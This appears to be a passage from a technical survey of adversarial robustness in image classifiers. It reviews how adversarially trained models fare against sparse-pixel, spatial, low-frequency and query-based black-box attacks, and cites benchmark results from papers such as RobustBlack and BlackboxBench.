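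The exact values are uncertain. In a separate test on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, also at distances between 1 and 2, the typical curvature was 4.4 to 6.0 instead of 0.53, depending on how many queries were used for the first estimate of the normal. The ImageNet measurements describe an early stage of an attack, because their distances are much larger than the 3.6 that DeepFool needed on the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

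Flatter boundaries did not make the robust models quicker to attack. Because convergence speeds differed, Sun ran the attack for 30 iterations on robust CIFAR-10 models and 20 on the ordinary one, and for 60 and 40 on ImageNet. Within a single ordinary model, however, untargeted attacks converged faster than targeted ones and also encountered flatter boundaries, with typical curvatures of 0.17 versus 0.53 on CIFAR-10 at distances between 1 and 2. Untargeted attacks are also easier because any wrong class will do. Sun therefore warns against using curvature alone to predict how quickly an attack will succeed.

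## Searches outside the set of perturbations used in training

Even perfect adversarial training protects only against the changes in its perturbation set. Attackers can search outside that set using very simple changes, such as changing single pixels, shifting the picture or adding a smooth pattern. Most of the experiments described here date from 2017 to 2019, but developers still have no training method that protects well against all of these changes.

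### How little the balls overlap

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Two changes that both look minor can have very different sizes, depending on the norm:

| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four pixels from black to white | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Every pixel by 0.05 | 784 | 1.4 | 0.05 |
| Every pixel by 0.3 | 784 | 8.4 | 0.3 |

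Of the first and last changes, the usual ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3 contains only the last, and an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.5 contains only the first. A change's ℓ∞ norm is never larger than its ℓ2 norm, so a model that resists every ℓ∞ change up to 0.3 also resists every ℓ2 change up to 0.3, but that is only a fifth of the 1.5 radius. The model has no guarantee against ℓ0 changes, because an attacker who may alter only one pixel can change that pixel's value by more than 0.3.

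### An MNIST model that needs fewer altered pixels

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues tested perturbations outside the ℓ∞ ball used in training. They attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, and compared it with an ordinary network.

The Pointwise Attack was designed for the ℓ0 norm and needs only the model's predicted labels. It turns random pixels black or white until the model misclassifies the image. It then restores the changed pixels one at a time, keeping each restoration that leaves the image misclassified, and stops when restoring any remaining changed pixel would correct the prediction.

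The table gives the median size of the change that fooled each network, with the resulting robustness gain.

| Norm and attack | Ordinary network | ℓ∞-trained network | Robustness gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, best of all attacks | 0.08 | 0.34 | 4.3 |
| ℓ2, PGD | 1.1 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| ℓ2, Boundary Attack | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| ℓ0, random black and white pixels | 44 | 13.5 | 0.3 |
| ℓ0, Pointwise Attack | 9 | 4 | 0.4 |

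A gain below 1 means that the adversarially trained network was easier to fool than the ordinary one. The Pointwise Attack had to change nine pixels to fool the ordinary network and four to fool the trained one. When the attacker could change twelve pixels, the ordinary network still classified 19% of images correctly and the trained network 0%. Even without a search, random black and white pixels fooled the trained network with less than a third as many pixels as the ordinary network required.

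In the ℓ2 norm, training appeared to make the network more than four times as robust when measured with PGD alone, but only 1.2 times as robust when measured with the Boundary Attack, which uses only labels. Attacks that estimated the gradient from scores did not reveal the problem either. PGD with estimated gradients needed a median change of 3.4, more than twice what the Boundary Attack needed.

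The ℓ0 result directly shows adversarial training helping a query-based attacker. It is weaker evidence that the nearest error moved closer to the image, because both ℓ0 attacks were gradient-free and may have missed closer errors on the ordinary network. The Pointwise Attack certainly misses some errors. Schott and colleagues proposed two models that compare an image with what a generative model of each digit can produce. *Sparse-RS* (2020) used a random search over which pixels to change, which raised these models' error rates from 31% and 23% under the Pointwise Attack to 55% and 51%.

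### Why gradients miss these errors

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) traced the cause to the first layer of the trained MNIST network. Nearly all of its filters had tiny weights. The other three acted as thresholds, with output that stayed at zero until a pixel's brightness passed about 0.3 or 0.7 and then rose steadily.

Thresholds are a good defence against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are fully black or white, so the attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, which leaves the output of every threshold unchanged. An attacker working in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the sizes of all the pixel changes) or the ℓ2 norm can push a few black pixels well past 0.3. But the threshold's gradient is zero until a pixel reaches the threshold, so it gives PGD no information about which pixels to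 push. The loss looks like the staircase in the earlier example, and an attacker who tries large changes can find the next step down.

Tramèr and Boneh trained their own network in the same way and tested it on 1,000 images, with an ℓ1 limit of 10 and an ℓ2 limit of 2. The figures are the accuracy that remained:

| Norm and attack | Ordinary network | ℓ∞-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, gradient attack | 13.0% | 66.9% |
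| ℓ1, Pointwise Attack | 72.1% | 15.0% |
| ℓ1, worst attack for each image | 12.4% | 12.1% |
| ℓ2, PGD | 11.0% | 78.1% |
| ℓ2, Boundary Attack | 31.0% | 14.0% |
| ℓ2, worst attack for each image | 8.5% | 11.3% |

Adversarial training made almost no difference to robustness in either norm when measured by the most effective attack on each image. It did change which type of attack worked better, from gradient attacks on the ordinary network to label-only attacks on the trained one. A developer who knew that real attackers had no access to gradients would have been better off using the ordinary network against these label-only attacks.

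This explanation depends on MNIST's black and white pixels, and the reversal did not appear on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training there with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 raised accuracy under the Pointwise Attack from 29.6% to 52.7%, and accuracy under the worst ℓ1 attack for each image from 0% to 16.4%. Gradient attacks lowered accuracy more than the Pointwise Attack did on both CIFAR-10 networks.

Gradient-free searches can outperform gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may change only a few pixels. *Sparse-RS* reports that, on ℓ2-trained networks with a limit of 24 pixels, random search found errors on more images than any white-box attack tested. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) introduced a stronger white-box attack that beat random search on ℓ1- and ℓ2-trained networks, but random search remained better on ℓ∞- and ℓ0-trained ones. One obstacle for gradient methods is that an attacker can't always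 move smoothly between two changes that the ℓ0 limit allows. If the limit is ten pixels, the midpoint between two ten-pixel changes may alter twenty pixels and so exceed it.

### A conflict between norms

Tramèr and Boneh also prove that, for some data, no model can be robust to two kinds of perturbation at once. Their example has two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and many weak features, each of which is mostly noise but correlates very slightly with the label.

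Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A single one is almost useless. Their sum, however, has an average of 300 times the label and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. Now consider two attackers:

- An ℓ∞ attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 makes all the weak features lean towards the wrong label, but barely affects the strong one.
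- An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature, but can move the sum of the weak ones by no more than 2.

A model can resist the ℓ∞ attacker by relying on the strong feature or the ℓ1 attacker by relying on the weak ones. To see why it can't do both, take an input from class +1 and let the ℓ∞ attacker alter it. The strong feature now points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. Then take an input from class −1 and let the ℓ1 attacker flip its strong feature. The result looks exactly the same. Whichever answer the model gives, it is wrong in one of the two cases, so its accuracies against the two attackers add up to at most 100%. On average it does no better than guessing:

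$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(R(S_\infty)+R(S_1)\big)\ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here R(S) is the error rate when the attacker may use any change in S.

Real images are much less tidy than the data the theorem assumes, and Tramèr and Boneh don't claim that it makes adversarial examples unavoidable in practice. Their CIFAR-10 results fit a milder conflict, in which ℓ∞ training still helps somewhat in the ℓ1 norm. The theorem shows why adversarial training can make a model less robust outside the ball used in training, since it can push the model towards features that resist one kind of change but are easy to alter with another.

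### Rotating and shifting the image

Moving a white digit by one pixel turns some black pixels white, so the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 even though the digit looks the same. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height, or three pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

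They compared three attackers. One follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the angle and the shift for 200 steps. Another sends ten random combinations, and the last tries a grid of 31 angles and 25 shifts, or 775 queries at most. Accuracy fell as follows:

| Attacker | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, ℓ∞-trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 98.7% | 92.6% | 80.2% |
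| Gradient, 200 steps | 79.8% | 81.2% | 62.7% | 33.2% |
| Ten random queries | 73.3% | 51.2% | 20.1% | 19.4% |
| Grid, up to 775 queries | 26.0% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 6.0% |

On MNIST, the grid search fooled the ℓ∞-trained network far more often than the ordinary one, although the trained network was slightly more accurate under the gradient attack. Shifts caused the gap under the grid search. When the attacker could only shift the image, accuracy was 89.8% for the ordinary network and 34.1% for the trained one, but the two were almost equal under rotations alone. On CIFAR-10, the trained network did slightly better under the grid search, but both networks misclassified nearly every image.

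Ten random queries did more damage than 200 gradient steps in all four columns. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the rotation angle and the shift, and found many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. An attacker chooses only three numbers, the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts, so guessing can cover most of the possibilities.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that robustness to ℓ∞ changes conflicts with robustness to spatial changes nearly as severely as it does with robustness to ℓ1 changes. In their example, an attacker who can move the strong feature to another position can hide it among the weak ones. A model that expects the strong feature in one position then fails, while a model that ignores it and relies on the weak ones is vulnerable to small ℓ∞ changes.

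### How training shifts sensitivity to low frequencies

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured which frequencies a model is sensitive to. They added one wave pattern at a time, each with an ℓ2 norm of 4, to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded the error rate at each frequency.

The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much more robust at high frequencies but slightly less robust at the lowest ones. In a second test, Yin and colleagues used random noise with an ℓ2 norm of 8. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the adversarially trained network.

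For example, suppose that pictures of one class have a faint checkerboard texture that raises and lowers brightness by 2 levels, and broad shading that varies it by 40. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 8 levels can reverse the checkerboard completely but can only weaken the shading. Training against this attacker teaches the model to ignore the checkerboard and rely on the shading. The model then resists fine noise, but fog or uneven lighting, which changes the shading by far more than 8 levels, harms it more than before.

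Real networks use such faint patterns. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet models on images with the low frequencies removed, and some were more than 50% accurate using details nearly invisible to people. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a small perturbation can overwrite high frequencies more easily than low ones.

Tests with ordinary image damage partly support this account. These are accuracies averaged over five levels of severity:

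| CIFAR-10 images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 68.8% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% |
| Lower contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% |

Fog and lower contrast are mostly low-frequency changes. The fog result is clear, because the trained network scored 17 points below the ordinary network on foggy images, compared with 9 points below on unaltered ones. The contrast result is unclear, because the trained network kept 88% of its unaltered-image accuracy, slightly more than the ordinary network's 85%. Its lower score on low-contrast images therefore mostly reflects its lower accuracy on unaltered images.

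Frequency does not fully explain robustness to fog either. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. It became more robust to low-frequency noise but less robust to fog, with 46% accuracy in the thickest fog compared with 74% for the ordinary network.

Later work found a similar shift. *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 improved robustness to high-frequency changes but reduced robustness to low-frequency ones. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) found that, on ImageNet, the perturbations that fooled an adversarially trained model had more low-frequency energy than those that fooled an ordinary model.

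### Attacks with smooth patterns

Attackers can use fewer queries by searching only low-frequency perturbations, as GeoDA does. If adversarial training leaves models relatively weak against such perturbations, this restriction should also help against adversarially trained models in particular.

*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) tested this on ImageNet models from a 2017 defence competition. The paper mainly targeted a network with ensemble adversarial training, both alone and behind the image filters of the four best entries. The attack used gradients with momentum, limited ℓ∞ changes to 16/255, and kept only some of each perturbation's frequencies. One version kept the lowest 128 by 128 of the 299 by 299 frequencies, about 18%. Others kept the same number of high, middle or random frequencies.

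Only the low-frequency version did better than the unrestricted attack, so the smaller number of dimensions does not explain the improvement. When Sharma and colleagues used other adversarially trained models to generate the perturbations, the defended networks were roughly as vulnerable as an ordinary one. The filter from the winning entry gave no extra protection. Restricting the attack to low frequencies made it slightly less effective against ordinary models.

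These were white-box and transfer attacks, so they show where the errors were but don't measure how many queries it takes to find them. The changes were also not large by the usual measure, because the ℓ∞ limit bounded them. The errors arose because the training attack had rarely produced smooth changes. The target's training relied on one-step attacks, which are already weak, and the result did not carry over to CIFAR-10. On the network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD, the white-box attack succeeded on 54.6% of images using all frequencies, 37.0% using only the lowest 8 by 8 frequencies, and 26.5% using only the lowest 4 by 4. Sharma and colleagues think 32-by-32 images have too few frequencies for the restriction to help.

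Co, de Maupeou and colleagues (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, attacked networks using only queries. Procedural noise is a computer-graphics technique for generating textures such as clouds or marble from a short formula. Their version of Perlin noise, the more effective of the two types they tried, has only four adjustable numbers, so an attacker searches four dimensions instead of hundreds of thousands.

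They drew 1,000 random patterns of each type, again with a limit of 16 brightness levels, and added each one to 5,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the share of images that at least one pattern made the network misclassify:

| Pattern | Ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 | After ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| Independent noise in each pixel | 38.7% | 37.5% |
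| Gabor noise | 81.1% | 72.7% |
| Perlin noise | 87.0% | 79.4% |

Adversarial training helped by less than 9 points. It helped more against an attacker who reuses a single pattern for every image. One Perlin pattern fooled the ordinary network on 58.2% of images and the adversarially trained network on 45.9%.

Patterns with broad bands worked best against the adversarially trained network. For Gabor noise, the share of images fooled correlated with band width on every network tested. The correlation was at least 0.52 on each network and highest on the adversarially trained one, at 0.90. The Perlin patterns that worked best against ordinary networks had narrow bands, and adversarial training partly blocked these. Co and colleagues suggest that the gradient attacks used in training mostly produced fine patterns.

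If the model returns scores, the attacker can use them to choose the four numbers. Co and colleagues did this with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to pick the next query. With a limit of 100 queries, the attack fooled an ordinary Inception-v3 on 91.6% of the images that the model had classified correctly, and successful attacks took 7 queries on average. Bandits, which searches far more dimensions, succeeded on 36.7% with the same limit. Raising the limit to 1,000 added only about one percentage point for Perlin noise, since four numbers can describe only a limited range of patterns, but Bandits reached 96.9% with 10,000 queries.

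### Training on several kinds of change

The obvious remedy is to put more kinds of change into the perturbation set. Tramèr and Boneh ran one attack per kind of change on every training image and trained on whichever result had the highest loss. These are their CIFAR-10 results, with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 and an ℓ1 radius of 2000/255:

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ1 attacks | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
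| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The last column shows union accuracy, the share of images the model classifies correctly under both kinds of attack. Training on both raised it from 16.4%, with ℓ∞ training alone, to 61.1%, but lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks by about 5 points. Each added kind of change requires more compute because it needs its own attack on every batch.

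On MNIST, the same method did much worse. Networks trained separately against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks reached 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% accuracy against those attacks, but a single network trained against all three had a union accuracy of only 52.4%. It had learned the threshold filters again, so part of its apparent ℓ1 and ℓ2 robustness was gradient masking. Its accuracy was 75.7% under ℓ2 PGD but only 59.7% under the Boundary Attack. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training against gradient-free attacks instead, although this takes more computation.

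Engstrom and colleagues showed that training on rotations and shifts can make a model more robust to them. They tried ten random combinations of rotation and shift on each training image and trained on the worst one, so they needed no gradients with respect to the angle or shift. Training took about six times as long. Accuracy under the grid search rose from 26.0% to 97.3% on MNIST, from 2.8% to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 31.4% to 52.8% on ImageNet, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

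An attacker can also combine changes that the developer trained against separately. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against both ℓ∞ changes and rotations with shifts. The network was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to choose one kind, and 56.0% accurate when the attacker could mix a weaker version of each. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by only about 3 points.

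Adversarial training can also use sparse changes directly. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) trained CIFAR-100 networks against changes of up to 60 pixels and tested them with 10-pixel changes. Random search succeeded much more often on 32-by-32 traffic sign images than earlier work had found on 224-by-224 images, because smaller images leave fewer combinations to try.

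Researchers now more often test models on perturbations that training left out. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) takes models trained against a single ℓ∞ attack and tests them on 23 kinds of perturbation, including AutoAttack in three norms and common image damage. Methods that train on several norms are still improving. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on weight statistics to an earlier multi-norm method and reports the best union accuracy so far for its CIFAR-10 set-up.

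The gains are small on harder datasets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a network that sends each input to one or more specialised sub-networks. On ImageNet-100, a hundred-class version of ImageNet, its union accuracy over the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms was 39.65%, compared with 37.52% and 35.84% for two earlier methods. On CIFAR-100 it was 18.23%, compared with 15.86% and 15.21%, so an attacker free to choose among the three norms could still make the network fail on more than 80% of images.

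## Measured black-box robustness of adversarially trained image models

Adversarial training usually protects image models well against attackers who can make only small changes to an image, even if they can query the target. The broadest evidence comes from *RobustBlack*, in which Djilani and colleagues ran the same black-box attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. Previously, researchers had mostly tested new black-box attacks on undefended models. *TransferBench*, a 2025 benchmark, criticises earlier tests of ensemble-based transfer attacks for leaving out robust targets.

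### Thirteen attacks on a ResNet-50

Djilani and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, so that a difference in architecture could not affect the result. They used 5,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, limited ℓ∞ changes to 4/255 and counted any wrong class as a success. Nine of the thirteen attacks were transfer attacks built on an ordinary surrogate. The other four sent queries to the target:

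- **Square Attack** used the model's scores and up to 1,000 queries per image.
- **SignFlip** used only labels, also with up to 1,000 queries. The attacker repeatedly shrinks the perturbation and flips some of its signs at random.
- **BASES** is a hybrid attack. The attacker builds each image on ten ordinary surrogates and uses the target's answers to decide how much weight to give each one.
- **TREMBA** is also a hybrid. The attacker trains a network to generate perturbations that fool four ordinary surrogates, then uses NES to search that network's compressed representation with about 4,000 queries.

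The table gives attack success rates for these four attacks and three of the transfer attacks. MI-FGSM adds momentum to PGD, TI-FGSM smooths the gradient across neighbouring pixels, and LGV attacks many slightly different versions of the surrogate.

| Attack | Type | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI-FGSM | Transfer | 43.6% | 2.3% |
| MI-FGSM | Transfer | 57.8% | 1.5% |
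| LGV | Transfer | 90.1% | 1.3% |
| BASES | Hybrid | 81.1% | 2.8% |
| TREMBA | Hybrid | 89.6% | 3.6% |
| SignFlip | Labels only | 40% or less | 4.3% |
| Square Attack | Scores | 79.0% | 16.1% |

LGV and TREMBA were the strongest of these attacks on the ordinary network but almost useless on the adversarially trained one. Square Attack did much better there, probably because it tests every change on the target itself instead of using an ordinary surrogate to choose perturbation directions.

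These success rates cover only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so they don't show how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The reported figures imply that the adversarially trained network classified about 62% of unaltered images correctly, while an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% correctly. Under Square Attack, the adversarially trained network would still classify about 52% of all images correctly, compared with about 16% for the ordinary one.

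Djilani and colleagues don't fully specify the conditions for their Square Attack success rates. The 16% rate against the adversarially trained network is for a radius of 4/255 and 1,000 queries. They compare it with 79.04% against the ordinary network, which suggests the same conditions, but they don't state the radius for the second figure. They also report a 79% success rate at 16/255 with twice as many queries. This rate seems to be for the adversarially trained network, because they cite it when describing how the gap between the two networks narrows. But elsewhere they call TREMBA the only attack whose success rate rises above 30% at very large radii.

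If the 79.04% was also measured at the larger radius, the drop to 16% would overstate the benefit of adversarial training. The broader finding does not depend on that number, because the tables give results for BASES, TREMBA and all nine transfer attacks at 4/255 on both networks, and every one did far worse on the adversarially trained network.

### Errors that exist and errors that attackers find

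Djilani and colleagues then attacked nine models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The first three models in the table below had standard adversarial training. The other four combined it with heavy data augmentation, regularisation, weight averaging and extensive pretraining. The figures are success rates at 4/255:

| Model | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip | TREMBA |
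|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.60% | 4.06% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 4.29% | 3.56% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.79% | 3.22% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 8.90% | 1.63% | 1.34% |
| Swin-B | 27.14% | 8.71% | 1.28% | 1.14% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.42% | 1.47% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.65% | 1.25% |

Models that were more robust to AutoAttack were generally also more robust to the black-box attacks. From the ResNet-18 to the Swin-L, AutoAttack's success rate fell by about half and Square Attack's by slightly more. The containment argument predicts this pattern when training removes errors from the perturbation set rather than making them harder for gradient attacks to find.

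With a limit of 1,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded on 41% as many images as AutoAttack for the ResNet-18 and 33% as many for the Swin-L. AutoAttack should do better because it includes Square Attack, but a black-box attacker with more than 1,000 queries could probably find some of the errors that Square Attack missed. In Chen and Gu's CIFAR-10 tests, which allowed 40,000 queries, Square Attack found nearly as many errors in a PGD-trained network as white-box PGD did. AutoAttack's figure is therefore a better guide than the Square Attack figures to what an attacker with many more queries could achieve.

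### Larger perturbations and more queries

Allowing larger perturbations helped the attackers much more than allowing extra queries. These are the success rates of the two hybrid attacks on both ResNet-50 networks:

| Attack and network | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASES, ordinary | 81.1% | 96.1% | 99.6% |
| BASES, adversarially trained | 2.8% | 5.1% | 13.8% |
| TREMBA, ordinary | 89.6% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
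| TREMBA, adversarially trained | 3.6% | 9.5% | 32.7% |

At 16/255, both attacks fooled the ordinary network on nearly every image but failed on most images against the adversarially trained network. Adversarial training can evidently give some protection well beyond the small radius used in the main tests, though TREMBA's success rate rose ninefold.

Extra queries made TREMBA noticeably more successful, although Djilani and colleagues describe their effect as negligible. When they doubled the query budget at 16/255, TREMBA's success rate rose from 32.7% to 37.8% on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and from 16.4% to 20.5% on the Swin-L, where a quarter more attacks succeeded. The success rate of BASES rose only from 13.8% to 14.1%, which does fit their description.

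They also quadrupled both attacks' budgets at 4/255. TREMBA then reached 5.2% on the adversarially trained network, and BASES stayed below 3%. BASES used the extra budget for more computation on the surrogates, not more queries to the target. A small budget therefore probably doesn't explain why the hybrid attacks failed, but these tests don't show how well Square Attack would do at 4/255 with more than 1,000 queries.

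Transfer attacks gained little from extra computation. With five times as many iterations at 16/255, MI-FGSM rose from 10.5% to 12.7% on the adversarially trained network and LGV from 15.2% to 16.4%.

### Little difference among the best models

Among the most robust models, further gains in robustness to AutoAttack brought almost no improvement against black-box attacks. Moving from ConvNeXt-B to the larger ConvNeXt-L lowered AutoAttack's success rate by 2 percentage points but Square Attack's by only 0.3. SignFlip succeeded slightly less often on the larger ConvNeXt but slightly more often on the larger Swin. Djilani and colleagues conclude that a larger model does not guarantee better black-box robustness.

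The levelling off may simply be because these models hardly differ under AutoAttack either. If Square Attack succeeds on about a third as many images as AutoAttack, a 2-point improvement under AutoAttack should lower Square Attack's success rate by only about 0.7 points. Most transfer attacks already succeeded on less than 1% of images, leaving little room for improvement.

The training method seems to have mattered more than model size. Square Attack succeeded on 15.1% of images against WideResNet-50-2 (69 million parameters) and 8.7% against Swin-B (88 million). The models also differ in architecture, so training may not account for the whole difference.

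### The ensemble that ranked second

One model did much worse against several black-box attacks than its leaderboard position suggested. It ranked second on RobustBench and combines two large networks, one adversarially trained and one ordinary, to balance robustness with accuracy on unaltered images. At 4/255, the attack success rates were:

| Attack | Ensemble, ranked 2nd | Swin-L, ranked 1st | ResNet-50, ranked 18th |
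|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 25.48% | 25.98% | 43.84% |
| MI-FGSM | 2.03% | 0.56% | 1.68% |
| DI-FGSM | 2.65% | 0.85% | 2.20% |
| BASES | 4.77% | 1.26% | 2.83% |
| TREMBA | 2.94% | 1.25% | 3.56% |

The ensemble did worse than the much older ResNet-50 design under seven attacks, including MI-FGSM, BASES and DI-FGSM, a transfer attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step. However, the ensemble made far fewer errors than ResNet-50 under AutoAttack.

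The ensemble and the Swin-L had nearly the same error rate under AutoAttack, but the ensemble's errors were easier to find with ordinary surrogates. BASES succeeded on about a fifth as many images as AutoAttack did against the ensemble, and on only a twentieth as many against the Swin-L.

Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ensemble's weakness comes from its ordinary network. A perturbation built on ordinary surrogates often fools other ordinary networks, and a confident wrong answer from the ordinary half can outweigh a less confident correct answer from the adversarially trained half. Suppose, for illustration, that the adversarially trained half gives the correct class a probability of 0.45 and a wrong class 0.35, while the ordinary half gives them 0.05 and 0.90. A simple average is 0.25 for the correct class and 0.625 for the wrong one, so the ensemble makes an error that its adversarially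 trained half would have avoided. The real ensemble combines its outputs with a non-linear formula, so this is only a rough picture.

When the attacker used adversarially trained surrogates instead, the ensemble did better than the Swin-L under eight of eleven attacks, which supports this explanation.

The ensemble's weakness also depends on the size of the perturbation. At 16/255, the ensemble was more robust than the ResNet-50 but less robust than the Swin-L under all twelve attacks that use surrogates. BASES, for example, succeeded on 10.1% of images against the ensemble and 13.8% against the ResNet-50. The seven attacks that exposed this weakness at 4/255 all use surrogates, so the results at that size do not show that Square Attack or SignFlip would have the same advantage.

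### Attackers with 100,000 queries

Adversarial training looks less protective when attackers have a much larger query budget. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested defended ImageNet models against attackers who could send up to 100,000 queries per image. The attackers could change each pixel value by up to 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 7.7/255. They had to make the model choose a particular wrong class, taken from the middle of its ranking for the image, which is harder than causing any error.

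Adversarial training considerably reduced the attacks' overall success rates. However, the attacks needed about as many queries on average against the adversarially trained networks as against an ordinary ResNet-50. Training seems to have protected many images without making the search longer for the rest, which the min-max objective allows. Training could still have increased the number of queries needed for a given image, since the images on which attacks succeed against a trained network are probably the easier ones, which would lower the average.

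The results varied widely between attacks:

- SignFlip and RayS, which use only labels, succeeded on more than 70% of images against every defence tested.
- Three methods that build on HopSkipJump (QEBA, NonLinear-BA and PSBA) succeeded on around 40%.
- OPT and Sign-OPT, older label-only attacks that estimate gradients, often failed on every image.
- MCG, a hybrid attack that uses scores, had a success rate only 10% to 15% lower than on the ordinary ResNet-50.

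SignFlip's result is very different from the 4.3% that Djilani and colleagues measured on their trained ResNet-50. The attacker in *BlackboxBench* had a hundred times as many queries and nearly twice the perturbation size, although the goal was harder. The target networks also differed, and one of the two adversarially trained networks in *BlackboxBench* had trained against changes of only 1/255, so the attacker could make changes almost eight times larger than any in its training. Zheng and colleagues discuss the rates for all their defences together, which makes it hard to tell how much of SignFlip's success came from this mismatch.

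Djilani and colleagues' hybrid attacks used fixed, ordinary surrogates, whereas an MCG attacker uses the target's answers to make the surrogate behave more like the target. MCG's success also suggests that training that makes a model unlike ordinary networks may protect it less than they measured when the attacker can adapt the surrogate.

Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, a loss that the attack success rates do not measure. The ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of these images correctly, compared with 54.5% for the version trained against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 and 43.5% for the one trained against changes of 1/255.

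### Nine defences without adversarial training

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) were much more pessimistic about defences in general. They tested nine recent ones on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. On each dataset, seven of the nine raised accuracy under attack by less than 25 percentage points compared with an undefended network.

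None of the nine defences used adversarial training. Mahmood and colleagues left it out deliberately because developers can add it to almost any defence, and it would then be unclear which part had helped. The defences they chose transform or compress the image, combine several models, reject suspicious inputs or change the network's internal functions.

The attacker in this study uses queries to copy the target model rather than to search directly for inputs it misclassifies. The attacker starts with some or all of the target's training images, discards their labels and queries the target for new ones. The attacker then trains a surrogate on the relabeled images, runs six gradient attacks on it and sends the results to the target. Mahmood and colleagues call this an adaptive black-box attack; it is a transfer attack with a custom-made surrogate. They did not test attacks such as Square Attack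 or RayS, partly because small random changes to the input can disrupt such attacks.

Three defences passed the 25-point mark on at least one dataset:

- **Buffer Zones** did so on both. Several networks each see a differently transformed image, and the system rejects the input unless they all agree. Its eight-network version improved accuracy by 66.7 points on CIFAR-10 under MIM, another name for MI-FGSM, but lost 17 points on unaltered images.
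- **The Odds are Odd**, which uses a statistical test to detect altered images, improved accuracy by 31.9 points under the same attack on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, its average improvement was only 2.3 points.
- **Barrage of Random Transforms** passed the mark only on Fashion-MNIST, where a version with six kinds of transformation lost 15 points on unaltered images.

Rejecting inputs may have helped Buffer Zones and The Odds are Odd, because a rejected image gives the attacker no class label for training the surrogate.

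The results for k-Winner-Take-All contrast with those for adversarial training. This defence replaces a standard part of the network with a function full of jumps, which interferes with gradient attacks. Against this attacker, it did about as well as the undefended network or slightly worse, although its developers had expected it to resist black-box attacks too. The attacker could follow the surrogate's ordinary gradients, so the gradient masking in the target offered little protection.

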